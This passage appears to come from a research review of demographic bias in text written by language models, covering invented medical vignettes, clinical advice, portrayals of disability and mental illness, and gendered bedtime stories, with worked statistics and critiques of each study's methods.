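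Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what influenced an answer. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found an internal feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients and to words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration". When they strengthened this feature, the models more often predicted that a patient would become belligerent, but their written explanations never mentioned race. DeepSeek-R1's comments on prevalence are therefore a clue to the cause of its skew, but the real cause could be something it didn't write down.

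### One typical patient or a representative set

The models' behavior may not be a fault. A teacher who asks for one case of a disease probably wants a typical one, and the model answers each request without any information about the other 99. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that models may default to prototypical cases rather than representative samples.

Suppose that 60% of the people with a disease are women, and 100 teachers each ask for one case. A model could choose each patient's gender at random, with a 60% chance of a woman, or it could always choose the likelier gender:

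| Method | Women in 100 cases | Misrepresentation of women | Chance that a case matches a random real patient's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 60 | About 0 | 52% |
| Likelier gender every time | 100 | +40 points | 60% |

With the second method, each teacher gets the better guess, but the profession as a whole gets a set of cases with no men in it. The audits show what happens when thousands of people make the same request, as they do with a popular model. They can't show that any single vignette was a poor answer.

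Docking and colleagues report that their two models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender was already in the majority. The same exaggeration could raise the share of men from 61% among real heart attack patients to 93% among invented ones.

However, always choosing the most likely gender or race can't explain every result. Women make up slightly more than half of Americans with hypertension, so a model that always chose the likelier gender would make all these patients women, but GPT-4 made 88% of them men. For one condition, the share of Black patients in DeepSeek-R1's cases was 81 percentage points higher than among real patients, the largest such gap. Black people can therefore make up at most 19% of real patients with that condition. With five or fewer racial categories, the largest group must make up at least 20%, so the model was not choosing the most common race.

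In such cases, "typical" seems to mean something closer to a stereotype. Sarcoidosis is several times as common in Black Americans as in others, but most people who have it are not Black. A textbook is correct to mention the higher risk, but a model that makes the standard patient Black presents the group at higher risk as if it were the largest group of patients.

Post-training may make models favor one answer even more strongly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that when groups of raters disagree, preference training can make a model give the majority's answer far more often than raters choose it. In the standard formula, β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier version. If two answers start out equally likely, the trained model's odds of giving the first are the odds that a rater prefers it, raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of raters prefer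 the first answer, the raters' odds are 1.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the model's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it gives that answer 98% of the time.

Raters seldom compare two vignettes that differ only in the patient's race, so this calculation doesn't apply directly. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favor conventional answers over equally correct alternatives. It also notes that the effect is not universal, since some models produce too much variety.

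The randomness setting doesn't seem to be responsible. Zack and colleagues varied GPT-4's temperature from 0, where a model picks the most likely next word, to 1, where it samples words according to its probabilities, and the results barely changed. GPT-4's probabilities were probably already close to 0% or 100%.

### Asking for variety

Explicit instructions don't always make models write representative patients. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to assign demographics according to real disease distributions and to avoid stereotypes. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten conditions. For every model and every condition, the racial distribution of the patients still differed significantly from the real one.

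For sarcoidosis, the five models' results are identical once the correction for multiple tests is undone. That would be very unlikely unless each model had given all 100 patients the same race.

Models may be bad at following the instruction. Each case came from a separate request, so a model could match a distribution only by choosing at random. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes research in which post-trained models kept giving the same answer when asked for a random draw, although they could describe the correct distribution. A model can therefore state correctly that about 38% of sarcoidosis patients are Black and still make every sarcoidosis patient it invents Black.

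Prompting for variety can also overshoot. Andrew and Montalbano asked ChatGPT-3.5 for exam-style vignettes about five inherited conditions. In the first drafts, every patient belonged to the group that textbooks associate with the condition. They then asked how common each condition was outside that group and requested new vignettes. The share of sickle cell patients who were African American fell from 100% to 25%, and the share of beta-thalassemia patients who were Mediterranean fell from 100% to zero. From the birth rates they cite, roughly 70% or more of American babies with sickle cell disease are Black, so the first set had too many Black patients and the second far too few. (Each percentage comes from only 20 vignettes.)

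A more dependable method is for the teacher, rather than the model, to choose each patient's age, sex and race by drawing them at random from disease statistics and putting them in the prompt. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) develops a related approach that builds cases from national records of patients seeking care. Cases written by medical experts are not necessarily better, because according to the paper such sets are usually small and may not reflect the variety of real patients.

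### Advice about real patients

A model that invents too many Black patients with sarcoidosis doesn't necessarily give Black patients worse care. To test a model's advice, researchers change only the patient's race or sex in a case, a method called controlled prompt variation. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) points out that this method can't show why a model responds to the change. But a difference in advice is harder to justify with disease statistics than a skew in invented patients, because researchers can choose cases in which race and sex should not matter.

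Zack and colleagues also varied the patient's race and gender in 19 teaching cases, which significantly affected where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 7 of them. For a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, GPT-4 correctly ranked infectious mononucleosis first for every white man, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first. However, GPT-4 did not do consistently worse for any group across the cases, and it rated white men as the most likely to be exaggerating their pain, the reverse of a well-known bias against Black patients.

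Krieger and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes. GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis significantly lower for women in eight notes and for men in three. Most differences were small, and the notes all came from one hospital database.

Newer evidence on pain treatment is more reassuring. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a difference after correction for multiple tests. But they could not rule out sizeable differences in opioid prescribing, which could have been as large as 20 percentage points in their smaller study. The choice of model and settings mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93%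 of responses, depending on the model and settings.

How well a model does at inventing patients is also a poor predictor of how well it does at giving advice. Of the five models Xing and Gouliev tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases furthest from disease statistics, but only 2 of its 60 comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference in diagnosis. Grok 3's cases were closer to the statistics, but it had 8 significant differences.

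The two problems may also need different remedies. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off the feature associated with Black patients in the smaller Gemma 2 model, the share of Black patients in its vignettes about cocaine abuse fell from 88% to 46%. They then tested the Gemma models on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital note whether a patient was at risk of a condition. Switching off the features related to race had no effect in three of the five tests and only a slight effect in the other two.

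## Stories about illness and disability

A model could invent patients who match disease statistics exactly and still tell the same story about each one. Fewer researchers have studied how models describe life with an illness or disability, and the main recent comparison with disabled people's own writing uses social media posts instead of stories.

### Posts written as disabled people

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a particular person and write a post introducing themselves. For half of the posts, the prompt described a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or "a disability", and for the other half it said only "a person". Each prompt also gave a topic, such as the day's activities or a question for the community. Each model wrote 360 posts of each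 kind, for a total of 2,160.

For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums, one about disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. They kept only first-person posts whose writers identified themselves as disabled.

When the models wrote posts as disabled people, at least 96% of each model's posts were positive overall, while 53% of the Reddit posts were negative. A program trained to detect depression found signs of it in 47% of the Reddit posts but in only 16 of the models' 1,080 posts (1.5%). It found none in the 60 posts that GPT-4o mini wrote as a person with depression.

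Words such as "community", "journey" and "grateful" were more common in the models' posts, while the Reddit users wrote more often about jobs, pain, doctors and money. The models' posts also tended to move from challenge to growth to acceptance. In one of Gemini's posts, an autistic writer finds loud noises overwhelming but is proud of the talents that autism brings. Many of the Reddit posts had no such resolution. One autistic user described being constantly close to a meltdown and shutting down emotionally.

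Some of this contrast comes from the choice of human texts. People often visit a support forum because something has gone wrong, and "advice" and "vent" were among the words that distinguished the Reddit posts. The models had to write self-introductions, a more cheerful task. The depression forum can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 204 of its posts showed signs of depression, more than a third of the posts from the other five forums did too.

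A bigger problem is that the posts the models wrote as "a person" were also almost all positive, so the cheerful tone may have little to do with disability. To check, researchers would need Reddit posts by people without disabilities, which Bombieri and colleagues left out because such people rarely mention not being disabled. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) supports the explanation that models write positively in general. When models rewrote texts in an autistic or a neurotypical voice, both versions became more positive, and the increase was only marginally larger for the autistic one.

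The arc from challenge to acceptance is better evidence that models treat disability differently, because it was largely absent from the posts written as "a person", which mostly described a pleasant day of yoga, laundry and homemade pasta. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in machine-written stories are more likely to change than those in human-written ones, but if the arc were just part of that general tendency, it should have been common in those posts too.

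### Cheerful posts with more sadness in them

When the prompt mentioned a disability, all three models used proportionally more words associated with sadness and fewer associated with joy. This is compatible with the finding that they idealise disability, because the posts they wrote as disabled people were less cheerful than their other posts but still more cheerful than real disabled people's posts.

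To show this, Bombieri and colleagues found the words that most distinguished one set of posts from another, then looked up the emotions that a standard word list associates with them. The table gives the percentage of those emotions that were negative:

| Comparison | Models as disabled people | The other posts |
|---|---|---|
| With disabled Reddit users | 19% | 69% |
| With models as "a person" | 39% | 21% |

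The middle column describes the same 1,080 posts in both rows. The percentages differ because the distinctive words depend on what the posts are compared with.

An inspiring story also needs a hardship to overcome. The words typical of the posts about disability included "struggle", "battle" and "insurmountable" as well as "victory" and "proud". A post can therefore mention more hardship than usual and still be positive overall if it ends well.

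Bombieri and colleagues suggest that models learned the negative associations from the web and the upbeat tone from post-training. Their study did not test the effect of post-training, as the OLMo studies of occupations did.

Some of the added sadness may also come from how it was measured. The word list associates emotions with "disability", "blindness" and "palsy", so a story could score as more emotional just because it names the condition given in the prompt.

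The researchers also conclude that the models associate leisure and careers more with people in general than with disabled people. The evidence for leisure is fairly clear, since "adventure", "festival" and "delicious" were more typical of the general posts. The evidence for careers is weaker. The three highest-scoring words in the work category were "wait", "status" and "relevant", and "status" appeared in one of the prompts. "Career" itself only just reached significance.

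### Why praise can be a stereotype

In a story by GPT-4o, a blind woman named Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell fills the room. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) report that 33% of the readers who evaluated this sentence considered it ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). That was only about five people, all from the community the story depicts. They objected to the excessive praise and the low expectations it implied.

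The sentence presents making coffee as an accomplishment for Emily, and her blindness is the only reason in the story why it would be difficult. Critics call stories that use disabled people mainly to motivate others "inspiration porn". Even when such praise is sincere and contains nothing negative, it can reinforce the belief that disabled people can't usually do ordinary things.

Another story is about Emma, an autistic software engineer whose impressed colleagues gather to learn from her. In a version based on disabled readers' suggestions, her colleagues are happy that she fixed a problem, and she offers to teach them how to do it. She is just as competent in this version, but she decides to share what she knows instead of being admired for it.

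These examples can't show how common such praise is, because Smith and colleagues generated stories for each of seven disabilities until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in one. They then showed the chosen stories to 110 other disabled people. Even so, a majority considered the overall story ableist for only five of the seven disabilities. Readers often disagreed about individual sentences too.

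Measuring tone would not reveal this problem, and a detail such as Emily's sense of accomplishment would probably raise a story's score. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (Li, Kamaraj and colleagues, 2024) examined short stories and self-descriptions that language models wrote about 41 conditions, often combined with a gender or social class. On a scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), the stories averaged 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and 0.72 for Llama 3. Li and colleagues interpret GPT-4's higher scores as a reduction in bias but warn that very positive scores might reflect inspiration porn.

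Texts about depression consistently received low tone scores, which Li and colleagues also treat as bias. Bombieri and colleagues instead faulted posts about depression for containing too little distress. Both could be right about their own texts, but a tone score alone can't show whether a story about depression is too sad or too cheerful.

In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers talked with simulated people with Down syndrome whose answers drew on reliable sources. The caregivers found the content accurate but noticed stereotypes in the tone, structure and emotional framing of the replies.

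### Hostile narratives

Models can also produce openly hostile text about people with mental illnesses, at least under extreme conditions. In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) analysed 190,599 texts from Mistral 7B, a small open model. An earlier team had the model write these texts in chains, making each text more hostile than the last. Every chain started with a nationality, religion or ethnic group, not a mental health condition.

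People with mental health conditions became targets anyway. Magu and colleagues drew a network of the attacked groups, linking two groups when one followed the other in a chain. Mental health groups were 0.8% of the groups in the network but accounted for about 2% of the links, counting repeats. They also tended to be easier to reach from other groups. When a mental health group was paired at random with another group, it was the easier one to reach about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

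Being more central than average doesn't mean these groups were among the most attacked, because most of the more than 24,000 groups in the network appeared very rarely.

Magu and colleagues also found much more stigma when a mental health group first appeared than at the start of the same chain. But the model's output had usually become more hostile by then, so any group that appeared later might have received worse treatment. A fairer test would compare mental health groups with other groups that entered at the same stage. The study shows that hostility can spread to people nobody mentioned, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary stories.

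### Judgments about a person in a vignette

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, measured stigma more directly, but in survey answers rather than stories. They gave five models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. For each description, they asked 14 questions from an American survey of public attitudes, such as whether the model would be willing to live next door to the person or work closely with them, for a total of 1,008 questions per model.

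The models' instructions included guidelines for good therapy, one of which was not to stigmatise. Even so, GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. Four of the five models showed significantly more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Every model always refused to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. No model showed stigma towards the person with daily troubles.

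These are judgments about people in vignettes, and the models wrote no stories. A model could answer that it would not work with someone who has schizophrenia and still write an uplifting story about them. A model also has no neighbours or family, so it is unclear what its answers represent. Moore and colleagues caution that survey answers may not match a model's other behavior. Lum and colleagues found little relationship between results on short tests of gender bias and bias in longer texts, which is another reason not to predict stories from these answers.

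*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) keeps the original four types of vignette, adds four more and examines the models' reasoning for stigma. This could help explain the models' answers, but the paper still doesn't test for stigma in fiction.

### When a model reads the description

A description of a patient can influence a decision if another model reads it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested this with invented clinical notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each, and the researchers replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with doubting, blaming or degrading language. These are three of the changes:

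| Type | Neutral wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Degrading | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

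Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. The researchers also varied the patients' names and demographics, giving 1,920 notes per condition for each of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models then chose among four treatment plans. For a patient with obesity and knee pain, for example, the options were to continue the current plan, order a scan, refer the patient to a surgeon, or order both the scan and the referral.

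All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the altered notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed their choices significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Sentences expressing doubt reduced the intensity of treatment most. The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity. The wording affected their choices far more than the patient's race, gender or age, so a test that varied only patient demographics would have missed most of the problem.

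Asking the models to reason longer reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Having a model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well.

The replacements sometimes changed more than the tone. "Frequently overuses" describes a different pattern from "sometimes requires more", and a doctor might reasonably respond to that difference. Less intensive care is also not always worse, particularly when the more intensive option is a higher dose of an opioid. But these objections apply much less to the doubting example, in which the patient reports the same pain in both versions.

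The experiment shows one way a skewed description could do harm without changing anyone's beliefs. If one model summarised a patient's history in doubting language, a second model could recommend less treatment. Huang and colleagues tested only the second step, since they supplied the stigmatising language themselves.

### Dementia, HIV and other gaps

The evidence on illness and disability is much more limited than that on gender and jobs. Chen and colleagues collected 79,500 stories about occupations. Li and colleagues collected about 7,500 texts, only half of them stories, and automatically scored each text's tone and how favorably it presented a group. None of the studies of disability described here counted how often disabled characters appear when the prompt doesn't mention disability, or how often they solve their own problems.

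Research on particular conditions often examines tasks other than story writing. *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses models to find stigma in clinical notes. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) checks the advice that six models give to autistic users for 12 stereotypes about autism. The clinical notes experiment on obesity shows how models respond to stigma, but not how they would portray a fat character.

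Li and colleagues included Alzheimer's disease among their 41 conditions, but a tone score can't show whether a character with dementia makes any decisions. The closest evidence is about old age in general. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 about everyday topics such as online banking and career growth. A third of the prompts specified an older adult, a third a younger adult and a third just "a person".

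Younger characters helped the main character in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while characters of the same age helped in only 8%. Some helpers took control, as when a daughter decided to renovate her father's home for his safety. However, older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories and younger characters in 57% of theirs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The title's praise for Margaret resembles the praise for Emily because it treats her ambition as surprising for someone her age.

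The prompts asked for a story about a topic "for an older adult", which a model could take to mean an older reader. This ambiguity might explain some of the patient lessons in using technology. The stories for "a person" avoid the ambiguity about age. Only 15 of their 198 main characters were 60 or older, all in stories written by Gemini.

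## Stories that change with the child or the user

A request for a bedtime story for a daughter is ambiguous in the same way as a request for a story "for an older adult", because she could be the listener, the main character or both. A model can infer from the word "daughter" who will hear the story, but not what she enjoys or whether the hero should be a girl. If it still writes different kinds of story for daughters and sons, it is relying on what it associates with girls and boys.

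A user's name can affect a story even when the request doesn't mention anyone. Some chatbots remember users' names, so a user called Amanda and a user called John may get different stories from the same request.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues used one template for every prompt. A narrator, such as a grandmother, an uncle or the family doctor, mentions the family's roots in a particular country and asks for a story of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son. Sixteen models, 35 countries, 12 narrators, two children and five stories per combination made 67,200 attempts. The researchers discarded refusals, fragments and failed outputs, and kept 62,873 stories. The models ranged from a very small version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

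The researchers compared stories for daughters and sons that shared a model, narrator and country. Their main measure is the *log-rate ratio*. For agency words, the calculation goes like this:

1. Count the agency words and divide by the total number of words. The rate was 32.14 per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.88 in stories for sons.
2. Divide the sons' rate by the daughters' rate, which gives 1.085.
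3. Take the natural logarithm, which gives 0.082.

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a log-rate ratio converts it back to an ordinary ratio, which gives the percentage difference. For agency words, e to the power 0.082 is 1.085, so stories for sons had 8.5% more of them. For communion words, the log-rate ratio was −0.069, and e to the power −0.069 is 0.933, so stories for sons had 6.7% fewer.

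Logarithms treat increases and decreases alike. Doubling a rate gives 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, whereas the percentages would be +100% and −50%. They also make it easy to combine two results. Subtracting −0.069 from 0.082 gives 0.151, which converts to 16.3%. That is how much higher the ratio of agency words to communion words was in stories for sons. (The published estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for the mix of models, narrators and countries, but the adjustment barely changes these figures.)

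| Word list | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

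The largest percentage, for career words, has the weakest evidence because the list has only eight entries, which appeared about 100 times in all the stories for daughters and 220 times in all the stories for sons. The morality row is also misleading, because it counts words for both good and bad behavior. In stories for sons, words for good behavior were slightly more common and words for bad behavior were 19% more common, so the models did not simply make those stories more virtuous.

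Percentages also make the differences sound more noticeable than they are. A parent could not detect them from a single story, because they amount to about half a word. The stories averaged about 186 words, and a typical one had about 6.0 agency words for a daughter and 6.5 for a son. For communion words, the averages were about 9.2 for daughters and 8.6 for sons.

The direction of the difference was consistent, though. All 15 models with enough usable stories for a fair comparison had a higher ratio of agency to communion words for sons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Mistral 7B. Only the smallest Llama model produced too few usable stories to compare. GPT-4.1's ratio was higher for sons because it used fewer communion words for them and about as many agency words for both children, while Google's Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many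 communion words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the study, had the largest estimated difference, with a ratio about 49% higher for sons. One model is not enough to show a trend, but these results give no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

When the researchers pooled the models' results, both differences also went in the same direction for every country and every narrator. The agency difference ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to 16% for families from Iran. These figures describe how models respond to a country's name in an English prompt, not how people in those countries tell stories. The narrator's gender had little effect on agency or communion but a larger effect on words about sociability, which were 11% less common for sons when the narrator was a woman and 18% less common when the narrator was a man.

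Muthukumarana and colleagues did not collect stories by parents or children's authors for comparison, so their results can't show whether models stereotype more than people do.

### Checking the word counts

The word counts also can't show whether the differences come from the child's gender or the main character's. Models may write about girls for daughters and boys for sons, and describe girls and boys differently. Or they may write gentler stories for girls, whoever the main character is. Asking for a different main character could help a parent in the first case but not the second. Researchers would need to vary the child's and the character's gender separately to distinguish the two, for example by requesting a story about a boy for a daughter.

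The human ratings limit the claim further. The three reviewers, all aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, judged which story in each of the 50 pairs had more agency, more warmth and so on. If the word counts captured what readers perceive, the pairs with the biggest gaps in wording should also have had the biggest perceived gaps. This mostly held for communion, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But the correlation was only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and none of these differed significantly from zero.

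The communion result is therefore better supported than the agency result. A character can act decisively in a story with few words from the agency list. Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between agency words and perceived agency, but for now the 8.5% figure describes only vocabulary and doesn't establish that the heroes of sons' stories do more.

The researchers also tried a newer model, GPT Astra-6, as a reviewer, but its scores agreed too weakly with the human ones for it to be a good substitute for human readers. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, depending on the trait, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

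Finally, Muthukumarana and colleagues looked for the source of the differences inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Like Ahsan and colleagues in their work on invented patients, they moved activations from one prompt to another. A simple program could identify the child's gender from the activations at the end of the prompt with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then swapped these activations between matching prompts for a son and a daughter, at three layers. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. The effect of the swap did not differ reliably from that of the random change in any of the 12 comparisons.

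Without any swap, this model used 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. If the swap had made the model write as if for the other child, it would have closed those gaps, but the margins of error in all 12 comparisons rule out an effect that large. A likely reason is that the original word for the child was still in the prompt and could influence everything the model wrote afterwards.

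The matched prompts show that the child's gender has an effect, because nothing else differed between them. This null result doesn't contradict that, but the experiment leaves open where in the model the effect arises.

### Other collections of children's stories

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They listed each main character's attributes by hand for 1,000 stories and used GPT-4o for the rest. Attributes related to appearance were 55% more common for girls than for boys. The measure covers only the main character, so words about other characters don't affect it.

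Stories for non-Western children also emphasized heritage, tradition and family more than stories for Western children did. This is harder to judge, because a parent whose prompt begins "I am an Asian parent" may well want some of that emphasis, whereas mentioning only a daughter gives no similar reason to describe her hair.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from stories in English. For *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected about 350,000 stories in eight languages from three small open models. In every language, the two larger models used words about warmth and relationships more often in stories for girls. Other differences depended on the language and the model. The differences between Llama 3.1's English stories for girls and boys had little in common with those in several other languages, and some were reversed. The 8.5% figure may therefore not hold for a parent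 who writes in Arabic or Japanese.

The smallest of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no difference between girls and boys. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, not to fairness. A model that told every child the same dull story would pass any test based on differences, so a score of zero doesn't always mean that a model is fair.

Parents who leave out the child's gender may still influence the characters' gender through the traits they ask for. In the children's stories that Masoudian and colleagues collected, the male share of GPT-4o's gendered words rose from about 72% to 76% when the prompt included a stereotypically male trait, and fell to about 61% when it included a stereotypically female one. A parent who asks for a story involving empathy, a stereotypically female trait, is therefore more likely to get female characters, whoever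 the story is for.

### The same request under a different name

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, examined how a user's name affects ChatGPT's responses. *First-person fairness* means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards job applicants or others whom the user is assessing. ChatGPT can get a name from its Memory feature, which saves details from earlier chats, or from the user's custom instructions. At the time of the study, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

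The researchers took 1.1 million real requests from paying users and had several models answer each one as if it came from people with different names. For the main gender comparison, they used 30 common American names, 15 typical of women and 15 typical of men. They also sorted requests into 66 tasks, such as debugging code, writing a cover letter and writing a story. These tasks covered only about a third of what people asked for.

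Having people read so many private chats was neither practical nor desirable, so the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge. For each request and pair of answers, it decided whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an early version, the researchers also told the judge which group each answer was for. It labelled almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels. Hiding the groups reduced this problem.

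Chance also complicates the count, because a model seldom writes the same answer twice. In the conference version of the study, Eloundou and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prompt "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user was named Ashley and 5% of the time when the user was named Anthony.

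If we pick one answer for Ashley and one for Anthony at random, Ashley gets an education project and Anthony gets an engineering project about 47.5% of the time. The reverse happens about 2.5% of the time. The study's score is the difference between the two rates, so it would be 45 percentage points if the judge labeled every such pair a harmful stereotype. If both users had received education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, 25% of the pairs would match the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, so the score would be zero.

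The result for this request was also fragile. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between Ashley and Anthony disappeared.

Across a random sample of English requests, all six models scored below 0.1% for harmful gender stereotypes. Story writing had the highest rate of any task, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Answer quality did not differ significantly between women's and men's names. Story writing was also generally the most biased task when the profile stated an identity directly, as in "I'm a woman". However, stating the user's gender led to lower harm ratings than implying it with a name.

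For four of the models, the researchers also tested versions from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training. Gender bias in those versions was roughly 3 to 12 times as large. But in the OLMo models, post-training created or enlarged a surplus of women in stories about occupations. The same model could show both effects, since it could write mostly about women and still treat Amanda and John alike.

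The judge was fairly reliable on gender, where its ratings of 50 pairs of answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. It was less reliable on race, with a correlation of only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, so the study's low rates of racial stereotyping are less certain.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the chats are private, and the models are now old. Changing only the name while keeping the request the same also misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about.

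The researchers also had GPT-4o look for differences that weren't necessarily harmful. In the story-writing task, GPT-4o mini was slightly more likely to write a female main character for users with women's names than for users with men's names. When GPT-4o compared pairs of stories on this point, it picked the woman's story 52.7% of the time and the man's 47.3%, with ties counted as half for each. If it called a tie whenever both main characters had the same gender, this would correspond to a gap of 5.4 percentage points, such as 60% female leads for women and 54.6% for men.

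Stories for women's names also contained slightly more emotion, and stories for men's names were slightly darker. Eloundou and colleagues treat these finer differences as a proof of concept because the judge was more sensitive to them than people were.

### Rare harm and a steady shift

The two studies tested different situations, which partly explains why one found a harm rate below 0.1% while the other found a shift towards agency for sons in all 15 models. The child is central to the bedtime prompts, whereas the user's name is background information in ChatGPT, where the standard message that accompanies custom instructions describes the user's profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests. The overall harm rate also includes tasks such as solving mathematics problems, which leave little room for stereotypes.

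But both results could be true of the same stories. Suppose the number of agency words varies randomly from story to story (following a Poisson distribution), with an average of 6.0 for daughters and 6.5 for sons. If we pick one story of each kind, the son's story has more agency words about 50% of the time, the daughter's has more about 39% of the time, and they have the same number the remaining 11% of the time.

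A judge comparing these pairs would find nothing that looked like a harmful stereotype, especially since OpenAI instructs it to disregard minor differences, so the harm rate would be close to zero. But with about 31,000 stories of each kind, the gap between the averages would be far too large to explain by chance.

A harm rate counts the pairs with a difference serious enough to object to, while a word count adds up differences too small to object to individually. Vocabulary can therefore shift consistently even when the harm rate is low, though such a shift doesn't make any particular story objectionable.

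Small differences can still accumulate. A boy who heard one of these stories every night for a year would hear about 185 more agency words than a girl, out of roughly 2,300. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the company's research, similarly argues that individual users are unlikely to notice the differences linked to names, but that even rare patterns could be harmful in aggregate. Neither research team tested whether the differences affect the people who read or hear the stories.

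### Personalisation or stereotyping

OpenAI says some people might welcome main characters that match the user, while others might not. There is a reasonable case for matching. Rooein and colleagues note that people often prefer personalised stories because these can reflect a child's interests and experiences, and that parents may lack the time to invent them. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that using demographic information could, in some contexts, give the average user a more useful answer.

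Suppose 70% of girls prefer a female main character and 70% of boys prefer a male one. A model that chose the character's gender at random would satisfy half of the children, while a model that matched it to the child's would satisfy 70%.

Ignoring the child's gender isn't necessarily neutral either. If a model defaults to male characters, as GPT-4o did in children's stories and as Finkley and colleagues found for animal characters, ignoring gender gives girls mostly male heroes. Matching the hero's gender to the child's would give them more heroines.

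The objection to matching is that it fails the same 30% of children every night, the ones who differ from the average for their gender. A user's name is also much weaker evidence than the word "daughter", because names don't reliably indicate gender, and Amanda may want a story for her son or a crime story for herself. She can't tell that her name made a difference, because she never sees the story John received.

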